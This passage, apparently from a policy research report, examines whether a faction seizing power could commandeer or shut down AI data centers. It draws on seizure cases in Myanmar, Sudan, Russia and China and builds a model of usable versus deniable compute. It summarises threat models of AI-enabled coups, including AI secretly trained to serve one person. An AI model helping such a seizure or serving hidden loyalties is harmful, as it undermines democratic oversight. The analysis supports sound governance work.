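The German software company SAP also withdrew from Nayara in July 2025, and its case took much longer. SAP stopped providing maintenance, updates and the keys developers need to modify its code. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court in September 2025. SAP's Indian subsidiary replied that the support came from Germany and that its officials "would end up in a German jail" if they restored it, according to Bar and Bench.

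On September 21, 2026, nearly 14 months after the suspension, the court ordered SAP India to restore everything immediately. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that the judge found that the suspension was, at first sight, a breach of contract, because the contract put Indian law above any conflicting foreign rules. The judge also treated SAP India as a separate company that could provide the service whatever German prosecutors might do to its parent.

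| | Microsoft | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | United States | Germany |
| What stopped | Email, messaging and access to data | Maintenance, updates and developer keys |
| Effect on Nayara | Immediate loss of service | Growing risk of faults and security holes |
| Result in court | No ruling | Order to restore service |
| Time from sanctions to that result | 12 days | 14 months |

The order against SAP shows a limit to a host country's power over a local subsidiary. An Indian court can fine SAP India or punish its managers, but if the engineers and the software fixes are in Germany, as SAP argued, the subsidiary can comply only with its parent's help. A cloud company's Indian subsidiary would be in the same position if only the head office held the credentials.

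### What the case says about AI compute

In both disputes, the operator or vendor acted from outside India, and Indian ownership of the licences did not prevent it. Keeping Nayara's data in an Indian data center would not have helped either, because Microsoft could lock the accounts wherever the machines were.

The two companies' home countries probably explain part of the difference in speed. EU sanctions were domestic law for SAP, and prosecutors could charge its executives for breaking them. The US government had not ordered Microsoft to cut off Nayara. The United States sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025, but those sanctions automatically extend only to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties, and Rosneft's stake in Nayara was just under half. A direct US order against Nayara would have been a much harder test of whether an Indian court could get Microsoft's service restored.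 The comparison is at most suggestive, because it covers only two companies, which sold different services.

Replacing Microsoft's email was also much easier than replacing an AI cluster would be. Nayara found a stopgap within days, but a developer that lost 100,000 chips might find nothing comparable for sale. The disputes concerned only a customer's access to services, and nobody in India tried to take over Microsoft's machines or run something else on them. The case is therefore evidence only about the power to deny access, not the power to use the machines.

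Nayara was also asking a lawful court to enforce a contract, and Microsoft could comply without much risk to its reputation. If a junta demanded computing time, the head office might refuse even if that meant losing its Indian business, and employees might refuse too.

### Which partner could an Indian government press?

The Indian government has leverage over a foreign operator. It can threaten local managers, or threaten to withdraw tax benefits, building permits and access to more than a billion potential customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all plan to invest billions of dollars more in India and would not want to abandon their sites there. But if the pressure became too great, a company with most of its business elsewhere could lock the machines and write off the hardware.

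Reliance and Adani have no such exit, because their refineries, ports, networks and power plants are in India and their owners' families live there. Both groups depend on government licences and approvals in many industries, so an official could threaten an airport contract or a telecoms licence without mentioning the data center. Such pressure could also work in private, whereas newspapers reported Nayara's dispute with Microsoft within days.

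The government depends on these groups too, for fuel, ports and mobile service, so it can't easily punish them. The groups also have to consider their foreign investors and suppliers. Meta invested $5.7 billion in Jio Platforms, Reliance's digital business, in 2020, and Google is also a shareholder. If Reliance helped misuse Meta's machines, it could lose a partner and its access to American chips. That risk would probably deter Reliance from cooperating with a faction that looked likely to fail, but would deter it less once the faction seemed to have won.

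A conglomerate could deliver more at some sites than at others. At the Meta data center, Reliance could let soldiers in or switch off the power, but it probably couldn't run a program on Meta's servers. Where Jio owns and runs the chips, Reliance's engineers could assign them to a new user the same day. The engineers would also have some experience with open-weight models, because Reliance's joint venture with Meta offers such models to Indian companies.

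A faction in New Delhi would also need help from outside the capital. India's states run their own police and control most land, and the two big projects are in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat. The central government has the army and its own armed police, but a state government that opposed the takeover could delay those forces or protect the site. The chief minister of Andhra Pradesh has staked part of his reputation on Google's arrival, so he would have a strong reason to stop the faction from seizing the company's machines, unless he supported the faction.

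On December 1, 2026, Google and the state announced plans to assemble AI hardware locally, according to *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026). If the plans succeed, India will have more people who can repair AI servers, and perhaps a local stock of parts. A site cut off from Google could then keep its hardware working longer, but Google would still hold the credentials.

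## What happened when foreign-owned networks, firms and machines were seized or cut off from their owners?

Foreign ownership did little to protect a phone network in Myanmar, data centers in Sudan, airliners in Russia or two chip businesses in China. In each case, people there took control within days or kept it after the owner tried to remove them. Legal title mattered later, mostly for deciding who got paid. Those who held an asset could not always use it. Russian airlines could fly their leased aircraft the next morning, but the chipmaker Nexperia's plant in Dongguan needed most of a year to replace the silicon wafers its headquarters stopped sending.

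Each of these assets depended on its foreign owner in a different way. None was an AI cluster, but a cluster run from abroad can depend on its operator in several of these ways at once.

| Case | What decided the outcome at first | What decided it after a year | What the taker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor's network in Myanmar, 2021–22 | Location | Location, which had forced a change of owner | Power to deny at once, power to use through new owners |
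| Telecoms data centers in Khartoum, 2024 | Location | Operation, once service had returned | Power to deny, for a time |
| Leased aircraft in Russia, from 2022 | Location and operation | Location and operation | Power to use, at a rising cost |
| Arm China, 2020–22 | Operation | Operation, until a local regulator stepped in | Power to use |
| Nexperia's Chinese units, from 2025 | Location and operation | Location and operation | Power to deny at once, power to use gradually |

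### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran one of Myanmar's main mobile networks when the army seized power on February 1, 2021. Within days the new authorities ordered the operators to block Facebook and then to cut the mobile internet, and Telenor complied. The army could control the network without having Telenor's passwords because it could give orders to the engineers who did.

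The army also wanted to monitor the network, which Telenor was less willing to allow. In September 2021, Telenor said that to stay in Myanmar it would have to activate intercept equipment for the authorities, and that this equipment was subject to Norwegian and international sanctions. The head office in Norway could refuse, but the company's staff in Myanmar were in a much weaker position. DVB, a Burmese news organisation, cited reports that the junta's telecoms department was refusing to let Telenor executives leave the country.

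Telenor (2024) lists three ways it considered leaving Myanmar: handing back its licence, abruptly switching off the mobile network, and selling the business. It saw the switch-off as a possible response if the junta forced it to start intercepting communications. Some campaigners wanted the company to shut down and delete its customers' data before leaving. Telenor replied in *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data* that this would have put employees at considerable risk under martial law.

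So Telenor had the technical means to cut the army off from its network but judged that it could not use them. A cloud company with local staff could face the same choice. If its head office locked out a junta, the junta could still arrest the local employees, even if they had no credentials to hand over.

Telenor announced in July 2021 that it would sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. According to the AFP report in SpaceWar, the junta approved the sale only on March 18, 2022, and required M1 to bring in a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, which would eventually hold 80%. Telenor, which had written the business down to zero, said it had received $50 million, less than $3 for each of the network's roughly 18 million subscribers.

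After the sale, Myanmar still had a working network, with its staff and customer records, but the network no longer had a parent company that had to obey Norwegian sanctions. A register of owners would have listed the network as Norwegian for more than a year after the army began giving it orders.

Civil society groups in Myanmar filed a complaint about the sale with Norway's National Contact Point (NCP), which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The case ended with the NCP's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), published on December 11, nearly four years after the sale. The NCP cannot order compensation.

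Facebook, by contrast, had no office or investment in Myanmar and ran its service there from Singapore, so the government had no leverage over it, as PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, points out. After the coup, Facebook shut down accounts that the junta controlled. The army could block Facebook but couldn't force it to cooperate. A foreign-run cloud region falls between Telenor and Facebook, because soldiers can reach the machines but perhaps not anyone who can log in to them.

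### The Khartoum data centers

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, had been at war for about ten months when a telecoms blackout spread across the country in February 2024. According to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*, the RSF controlled the main Khartoum data centers of all three big operators. Zain was Kuwaiti-owned, MTN Sudan South African-owned and Sudani state-owned. All three had outages, so foreign ownership neither caused the outages nor protected operators from them.

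Accounts of how the blackout began differ. According to one carried by allAfrica, RSF soldiers raided the operators' main switches on February 4 and forced the engineers at gunpoint to cut off service. Four industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) said it began on February 5 and was complete two days later. But traffic data published by the Internet Society (2024) show a drop from February 2, so some of the early loss may have had another cause. An RSF source denied that the group was involved, according to The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say*.

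In the allAfrica account, the soldiers brought communications technicians to make sure the engineers obeyed. Soldiers can cut a cable or blow up a building without help, but can't easily tell whether an engineer has switched off a network. The RSF seems to have wanted a reversible shutdown. Unlike the Iranian drones that hit Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026, the shutdown caused no permanent damage, according to two industry sources in The New Arab's *Sudanese RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan*.

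A reversible shutdown would make sense if the RSF wanted to bargain. Darfur, a western region under its control, had been without service for months. RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service there, according to *Sudan left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*, a Reuters report in Shepparton News. A telecoms official blamed the Darfur outage on a lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions, which the engineers in Khartoum could not have fixed. If these accounts are right, the RSF could cut off service in the army's territory but could not restore it in its own, so it tried to use the shutdown to get Darfur reconnected.

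Sudani began restoring its network on February 12. Users in army-held Port Sudan and neighbouring states were the first to report a connection, according to Hit 96.7's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*. The RSF still held the Khartoum sites and had little reason to help the army, so Sudani had probably found a way to run part of its network without those sites. The recovery was slow, and the Internet Society recorded a disruption of 107 days. The blackout had been over for about a year when the army drove the RSF out of Khartoum in the spring of 2025.

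Of the five cases, this one comes closest to an armed group seizing a data center. An AI training cluster would be at least as easy to switch off, and its work would be harder to move elsewhere.

The RSF also had more leverage than a group that seized an AI cluster might have. Its blackout stopped payments and hindered aid deliveries in a country of almost 50 million people. If an armed group stopped a cluster that was training a foreign company's model, most local people would not notice.

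Police have seized data centers too, usually for evidence. In 2019 German officers raided one that hosted illegal online markets from a former military bunker, and took away servers. Investigators had to read the disks but did not need to keep the machines running.

### Leased aircraft in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying more than 400 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. Sanctions forced the companies to end the leases and demand their aircraft back. In March, Russia banned the export of aircraft. Very few of the planes left Russia, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, which represented one of the leasing companies.

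At first, Russia's airlines had everything they needed to keep flying, including pilots, mechanics and manuals. Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates on March 12 because it could no longer check that the aircraft were safe. Two days later, a new law let the airlines register the aircraft in Russia instead.

By revoking those certificates, Bermuda made it unlawful to fly the aircraft under its registration, but their engines could still start without its approval. Revoking a cloud server's credentials, by contrast, can keep the server from accepting new work.

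Maintaining the aircraft has been harder. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support in March 2022. Russian airlines have since bought parts through intermediaries in other countries, and by that summer they were stripping some aircraft for parts to keep others flying. This is expensive and leaves fewer aircraft to fly, but it has not grounded the fleet. 4 Pump Court (2025), a London barristers' chambers, noted in June that most of the aircraft in the main English insurance case were still in Russia and carrying passengers.

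AI chips would probably wear out slowly too, but they lose their value much faster than airliners do. An airliner can carry as many passengers in 2026 as it did in 2022, so it is still useful after an airline spends months looking for a part. If a faction took months to unlock a seized cluster, the cluster would lose much of its value in that time.

The lessors claimed on their insurance, and six actions over 147 aircraft and 16 spare engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, went to trial in London. Butcher (2025) explained in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* that each lessor's insurance had two parts, one for "all risks" and one for war risks. The insurers disputed which of them, if any, had to pay.

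A UK judge concluded that Russia's export ban had caused the loss of the lessors' jets, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025). The lessors could therefore claim under their war cover but not their all-risks cover, so they would not recover everything. AerCap, one of the claimants, was entitled to about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025).

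This ruling came 39 months after the export ban. As with compensation under investment treaties, the owners used their rights to obtain money but did not recover the machines. Some aircraft have also legally changed owners. In 2023 AerCap accepted $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and five engines on lease to the Aeroflot group, and gave up its title to them. By then the airlines had been flying the aircraft without AerCap's consent for well over a year, so the change in ownership again followed the change in control.

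### Arm China

Arm, a British company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, designs the processors used in most of the world's phones. ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reports that Arm sold a majority stake in its Chinese business in 2018. The business became a joint venture called Arm China, with Allen Wu as chief executive.

In June 2020 Arm and the other shareholders voted seven to one to replace Wu, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. An investigation had found that Wu failed to disclose conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave and kept the company seal, a stamp that authorises a Chinese company's official documents (TechNode, 2022). Whoever has the seal can act in the company's name, so the board could formally dismiss Wu but couldn't easily get banks, officials or business partners to deal with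 anyone else.

Wu ran the company for almost two more years and made it increasingly independent. Many employees may have sided with him. In April 2022 the company published a letter that it said over 430 staff had signed, promising to keep treating Wu as their leader, according to Goh and Lee (2022). The number may be unreliable, because the letter appeared on an official company account that Wu still ran.

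The dispute mostly ended when the local authorities recognised the board's choice. On April 28, 2022, Arm China filed a change of legal representative with the market regulator in Shenzhen. The regulator registered one of two new co-chief executives as its legal representative, issued a new business licence and granted a new seal. South China Morning Post took this as a sign that Wu no longer controlled the company. The next day Arm (2022) and the other majority shareholders announced that they had resolved the problem, although Wu still claimed to be in charge.

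The shareholders had had the votes since June 2020 but lacked the cooperation of a government office in Shenzhen. Ownership eventually helped because it determined whom the office registered, but this took almost two years and negotiations with the Chinese government. Even then, when Arm listed its shares in New York in September 2023, it warned investors that it did not control Arm China's operations.

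A company seal is a credential that exists in one place, and only an authority in the host country can replace it. A cloud operator's head office can replace most credentials from abroad, so a rebellious local manager at an ordinary foreign-run cloud region would have much less leverage than Wu had at Arm China. A disconnected sovereign cloud is closer to the Arm China case because it keeps its credentials in the host country.

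### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Before the dispute, it made most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom and sent them to plants in Asia to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan in southern China, according to the head of its Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

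The Dutch state intervened in Nexperia on September 30, 2025. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, says that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving production equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company he controlled. The minister's order let the state review and block decisions that could damage Nexperia's production or expertise in Europe, but it did not let the minister run the company, and it required normal production to continue. The letter denies that this was a takeover.

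The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further on October 7, after some of Nexperia's own directors had asked for an investigation. It suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator, and it kept these measures in place in February 2026. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, Yuching Holding, which has lost the majority of votes only for the duration of the proceedings. A dataset of owners would therefore still list Nexperia as Chinese, even though Wingtech can no longer direct Nexperia's headquarters.

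Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then lost control of its Chinese operations. The Chinese government restricted exports from the company's Chinese plants on October 4. On October 18 the Chinese unit told its staff in a statement to ignore the Dutch parent, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025). In *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accuses the Chinese entities of misappropriating their corporate seals, as Wu had done at Arm China, and of opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them.

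On October 26 headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, blaming the local managers' failure to pay (Malay Mail, 2025). Each side could now stop the other's work, because the Dutch side had the wafers and the Chinese side controlled the company's largest packaging plant. Some customers ran out of chips and had to halt production.

On November 1, the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order. Neither step brought the Chinese units back under headquarters' control.

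#### The March 2026 lockout

On the evening of March 3, 2026, Nexperia's headquarters disabled the office accounts of all staff in China. The Chinese unit told customers that employees had lost access to Microsoft's Office 365 and to SAP, the software that handles orders, according to Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026). This disrupted the process for turning customer-supplied wafers into production orders. The unit said on March 6 that most operations had resumed, according to Miller's *Nexperia China resumes operations after employee accounts disabled* (2026).

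Nexperia's headquarters described a smaller disruption, saying that it locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese side resolved any incidental effects within hours (Nexperia, 2026). It also said that since late 2025 the local managers had been separating their IT from the parent's, and had moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production to another network.

Both sides say that the plants recovered within days of losing their accounts, and nothing suggests that the lockout made the managers obey headquarters again. Both also had reasons to play the damage down, since the Chinese unit wanted customers to believe that it could deliver and headquarters did not want to be blamed for another chip shortage.

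Of the five cases, Nexperia's is the closest parallel to a cloud company withdrawing its credentials, but the parallel is loose. Nexperia's accounts gave staff access to email and order processing, and the factory machines could run without them. Losing access to a cloud region's control plane would be much more serious. Nexperia's local managers also had months to prepare. A junta would have that advantage only if it had planned the takeover with the operator's own staff.

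#### Two companies after a year

Replacing the wafers took far longer than replacing the accounts. The Chinese unit began looking for other suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, introduced a new production process with Chinese manufacturers by the end of March 2026, and reached trial production in July and August. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that the unit then announced complete Chinese supply chains for two types of chip. The 330 days are counted roughly from the Dutch order. The announcement came about 300 days after the date headquarters gives for stopping wafer supplies.

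In September the unit's head told Yicai that output at Dongguan was gradually recovering and that the three main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. The unit could therefore deny chips to Dutch customers immediately, but it needed ten months and the help of an advanced local industry to regain much of its ability to use its plant. Few countries could offer that help to a faction with broken AI servers.

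On the Dutch side, Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $389 million, up 9.3% on the previous quarter. That is still about 25% below the company's 2025 quarterly average.

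Courts in both countries have also intervened, with limited effect across the border. A court in Dongguan ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia (2026) replied that it did not control those subsidiaries anyway.

On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court also let its appointed officials look for investors. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

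Wingtech also says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest, which it rejected as expropriation. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the two halves could still reunite and that Wingtech should be compensated if they don't, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

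After 14 months, the company has split into operations inside and outside China, and ownership doesn't show who controls either part. Wingtech owns the whole group but controls only the Chinese part. Headquarters controls the operations outside China but not the Chinese subsidiaries, even though it holds their shares.

### Who was already running the asset

In four of the five cases, the people who ran the asset before the takeover kept it working. Telenor's engineers stayed with the network, Russian crews kept flying the same aircraft, and the staff of Arm China and the Dongguan plant still came to work. The RSF was the only group that came from outside and had to force strangers to cooperate, and the only one that gained nothing more than the power to stop others from using the asset.

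Five cases can't establish a rule, and these are not a fair sample, because a group that seized a locked data center, failed to use it and left might never make international news. But the pattern fits what an AI cluster needs. A faction that took over a domestic cloud company would start with trained people and working equipment, roughly as the Russian airlines did. If it seized a cluster run from abroad, it would start closer to the RSF's position, or worse off if nobody at the site could log in.

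Taking over AI chips may also be harder than the five cases suggest, because none of the owners had remotely locked the equipment. Remote locks hampered a smaller theft during the war in Ukraine. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken harvesters and other farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, where they would not start because someone had locked them remotely. A contact of the dealer said the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock, and could still make money by selling the machines for parts. A faction that seized a locked cluster could also sell its chips for cash, but it would not gain the computing power.

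## Which attribution tells us whether a domestic faction could commandeer compute?

Attribution by operator best indicates how much compute a domestic faction could use soon after taking power, while attribution by location best indicates how much it could switch off. Ownership matters mainly when the owner is local, because the faction can then threaten the owner or may already include it.

### Why a small group would want AI compute

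*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. Today even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can resign, and employees can talk to the press. If AI systems could do all these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

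The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone in charge of building AI systems could secretly train them to serve one person, and an army might later deploy them without knowing this. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters.

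They add that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asks how a minority of an army could beat the rest. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, answers that soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to fight each other. If a tenth of the army storms the main buildings and announces its victory on the radio, and nobody contradicts it, the rest may go along even if most of them preferred the old government.

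Keeping power can be harder than seizing it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. Powerful AI could replace some of the people who stop cooperating, so compute might help a faction more in the months after a coup than on the first day.

The report also gives a rough idea of how much compute this would take. It assumes that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100e by 2030. If AI systems were as efficient as the human brain, that would be enough to run between 1 million and 10 billion of them, each doing a person's work. The range is so wide because estimates of the brain's computing speed run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. With the same assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, a 50,000-H100e site would provide:

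50,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 operations per second

That is enough for between 400 and 4 million such workers. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end of their range is more plausible. If they are right, even a medium-sized data center could run a large bureaucracy.

But this requires a model that can do the work, and seizing chips doesn't provide one. A faction could run open-weight models, but its opponents could run the same ones, so it would lack the exclusive access that makes the report's third route so dangerous. In most of the report's scenarios, the plotters already have authority over the AI systems, so they don't need to storm a data center. Senior people at an AI company can also give their own projects more of its compute, which can make a model better as well as faster. OpenAI's o1 model raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80% when it had more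 computing time per question.

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three routes depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. A later response, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argues that Anthropic's Mythos model has made the early steps of a coup more plausible. It predicts that plotters would pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. That institution may be a developer that owns no chips and has no office in the country, so knowing where the chips are and who owns them would not identify it.

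### Four kinds of faction

A sitting executive that overrides the constitution starts with most of the advantages because it already commands the police and the regulators, and sometimes the power companies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Officials with that power could presumably also have a site cut off.

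An executive can prepare lawfully for years by buying clusters for ministries and hiring people to run them. Davidson's example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which went from a democracy to an authoritarian state with no single moment that everyone agreed was a coup. Rose Hadshar, Davidson's co-author, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual changes could also concentrate power in a few hands. Such cases may never involve seizing a data center, so the best warning sign would be growth in the compute that the government's own staff operate.

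A military faction can reach most sites within hours, but it has few people who can operate a cluster unless the armed forces run one themselves. It also has less time than an executive, because a coup that hasn't visibly succeeded within days may collapse. Operators would have a clear legal reason to refuse its orders, but their local staff might be facing armed soldiers.

Company insiders already have the credentials, so they don't need soldiers. A few administrators could reassign chips in several countries from one office, and a count of chips by location would not show this. But they don't control the buildings, so once somebody notices, the police or the building owner can cut the power. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point, that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Davidson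 and colleagues are more worried about insiders, and recommend security that even the most senior executives can't get around, such as requiring several people to approve access to a model without safeguards.

Regional rebels may hold a data center but rarely the operator's head office. The Rapid Support Forces were in roughly this position in Khartoum. Under any attribution rule, a national total overstates the compute such rebels could seize because it includes sites they can't reach, so an analyst would need to know each site's state or province as well as its country. For example, a faction that controlled only Gujarat could send fighters to Meta's planned site in Jamnagar but not to Google's in Visakhapatnam.

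### What the faction wants the machines for

The most useful attribution also depends on the faction's aim:

| Aim | What the faction needs | Most useful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Access to the site, its power or its network links | Location |
| Bargaining | A site that somebody else badly wants to keep running | Location, then owner and user |
| Surveillance and administration | A working cluster, an existing model and people to run them | Operator |
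| Training new frontier models | A very large cluster, researchers and months of steady work | Operator and user |

A blackout of AI data centers would silence few opponents, but it could still help a faction that has its own AI. Davidson says that plotters would gain a strategic advantage by denying their opponents access to similarly powerful AI. To do this, the faction would probably also have to block foreign AI services, since its opponents could otherwise use models that run abroad.

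To bargain, the faction needs a credible threat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. A faction that stopped a 200-megawatt site could cost the companies involved almost $400 million a month, on top of any damage to the chips. That might be enough to get money or concessions from a company.

The first phase of Stargate UAE would probably not be enough to pressure the world's AI industry as a whole. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large compute hosts with the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and suggest that a country with even a single-digit percentage of global supply could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. At 253,000 H100e, the first phase would be a little over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's total.

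Running existing models requires far more cooperation than causing a blackout, but much less than training new ones. Amodei writes that governments hosting large data centers "could in principle expropriate" them and run frontier AI at scale. He adds that this wouldn't let them advance the frontier, which is probably right. A faction with 50,000 H100e would have three times as many chips as the cluster in Meta's Llama 3 paper, but it would have little reason to train a model of that generation when it could download a better one.

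The faction can run frontier AI only if it also gets usable model weights. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that any version on a local data center will still fall behind without updates from the provider.

### A simple model

A rough model can show how these factors combine. Each site has five inputs:

- c is its capacity in H100e.
- q is the chance that the operator complies with the faction.
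- a is the chance that the faction can seize the site.
- u is the chance that it can then run the machines without the operator's help.
- s is the share of a seized site's capacity still working after a set time, such as six months.

If the operator complies, the faction gets the whole site. If the operator refuses, the faction has to seize the site, get it running and keep it running. Adding up the sites gives two totals:

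usable capacity = sum of c × [q + (1 − q) × a × u × s]

deniable capacity = sum of c × a

A hypothetical country has one large site run from abroad and a smaller one run by a local company. The large site is the size of the first phase of Stargate UAE, to keep the scale realistic. All the other values are invented and don't describe any real project.

| | Foreign-run site | Locally run site |
|---|---|---|
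| Capacity, c (H100e) | 253,000 | 50,000 |
| Operator complies, q | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faction can seize the site, a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Faction can run it unaided, u | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Share still working, s | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Usable capacity (H100e)** | **39,600** | **41,500** |
| **Deniable capacity (H100e)** | **227,700** | **45,000** |

For the foreign-run site, the calculation is:

253,000 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7] = 253,000 × 0.1567 ≈ 39,600

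The foreign-run site is five times as large as the other site, but the faction can expect to use slightly less compute there. It can expect to deny others five times as much compute there as at the other site.

These are averages over many imagined coups, and the possible outcomes at the two sites are very different. At the foreign-run site, the faction has a 10% chance of getting all 253,000 H100e, an 8% chance of getting about 177,000 by running the site itself, and an 82% chance of getting nothing. At the locally run site, it has a 70% chance of getting all 50,000, a 16% chance of 40,000, and a 14% chance of nothing. A faction that needed a working cluster in its first month would be much better off with the local one.

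Under the usual attribution rules, the same country would look like this:

| Measure | Country's total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Location | 303,000 |
| Ownership, if a local company owns all the chips | 303,000 |
| Ownership, if the foreign operator owns the chips it runs | 50,000 |
| Operator's home country | 50,000 |
| Model: deniable | 272,700 |
| Model: usable | 81,100 |

The total by location is close to the deniable capacity but almost four times the usable capacity. The total by operator is closer to the usable capacity, but it is too low because it leaves out the chance that the foreign operator gives in or the faction manages without it. The total by owner equals one of these two totals, depending on who bought the chips, but who bought them makes no difference in the model unless it changes the operator's behaviour.

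A local owner can change that behaviour. If it has the right to replace the operator, it could bring in a friendlier one, though this would take time and might mean rebuilding the software from scratch. The owner's engineers may also know enough to raise u. G42's chairman is the national security adviser, so both effects could favour a faction that included him. A foreign owner with no staff in the country would affect the result much less.

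#### Which inputs drive the result

Changing one input at a time at the foreign-run site shows how much each matters:

| Change | Usable (H100e) | Deniable (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,600 | 227,700 |
| Operator compliance, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 87,100 | 227,700 |
| Ability to run it unaided, u, rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 68,300 | 227,700 |
| Share still working, s, rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 43,700 | 227,700 |
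| Chance of seizing the site, a, falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 33,300 | 126,500 |

The operator's compliance has the largest effect on usable capacity, followed by the faction's ability to run the machines alone. Both depend on who operates the site and where the credentials and skilled staff are. Better guards, which lower *a*, nearly halve the deniable capacity but reduce the usable capacity by only a sixth. Spare parts and maintenance have little effect over a few months. Brookings also expects the security risks of overseas sites to vary with their operator, their workloads and the host country's alignment with the United States.

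The model treats compliance as all or nothing, but a frightened operator might hand over a tenth of the machines and stall on the rest. It also assumes that a compliant operator can deliver the whole site, though the developer could withdraw its models and the chip vendor could end support. Finally, the inputs affect each other. Once a faction has visibly won, operators are more likely to comply everywhere at once, so adding up separate sites gives a reasonable average but understates the chance of an extreme result.

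How much compute a faction could use also depends on how long after the seizure we measure it. In the first week, almost all the chips still work, but a faction without the operator's help has had no time to unlock them. After a year it may have found a way in, but more of the hardware will have failed.

### Three objections

One objection is that foreign operators will usually comply, to protect their staff or their investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has invested in the country than with one that serves it from abroad. If that makes compliance likely, a site's size matters more than its operator's nationality. The ranking of the two sites is therefore sensitive to the chance of compliance. With the invented values, the foreign-run site overtakes the local one once that chance exceeds about 11%. At 50%, the faction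 could expect to use about 134,500 H100e there, more than three times as much as at the local site.

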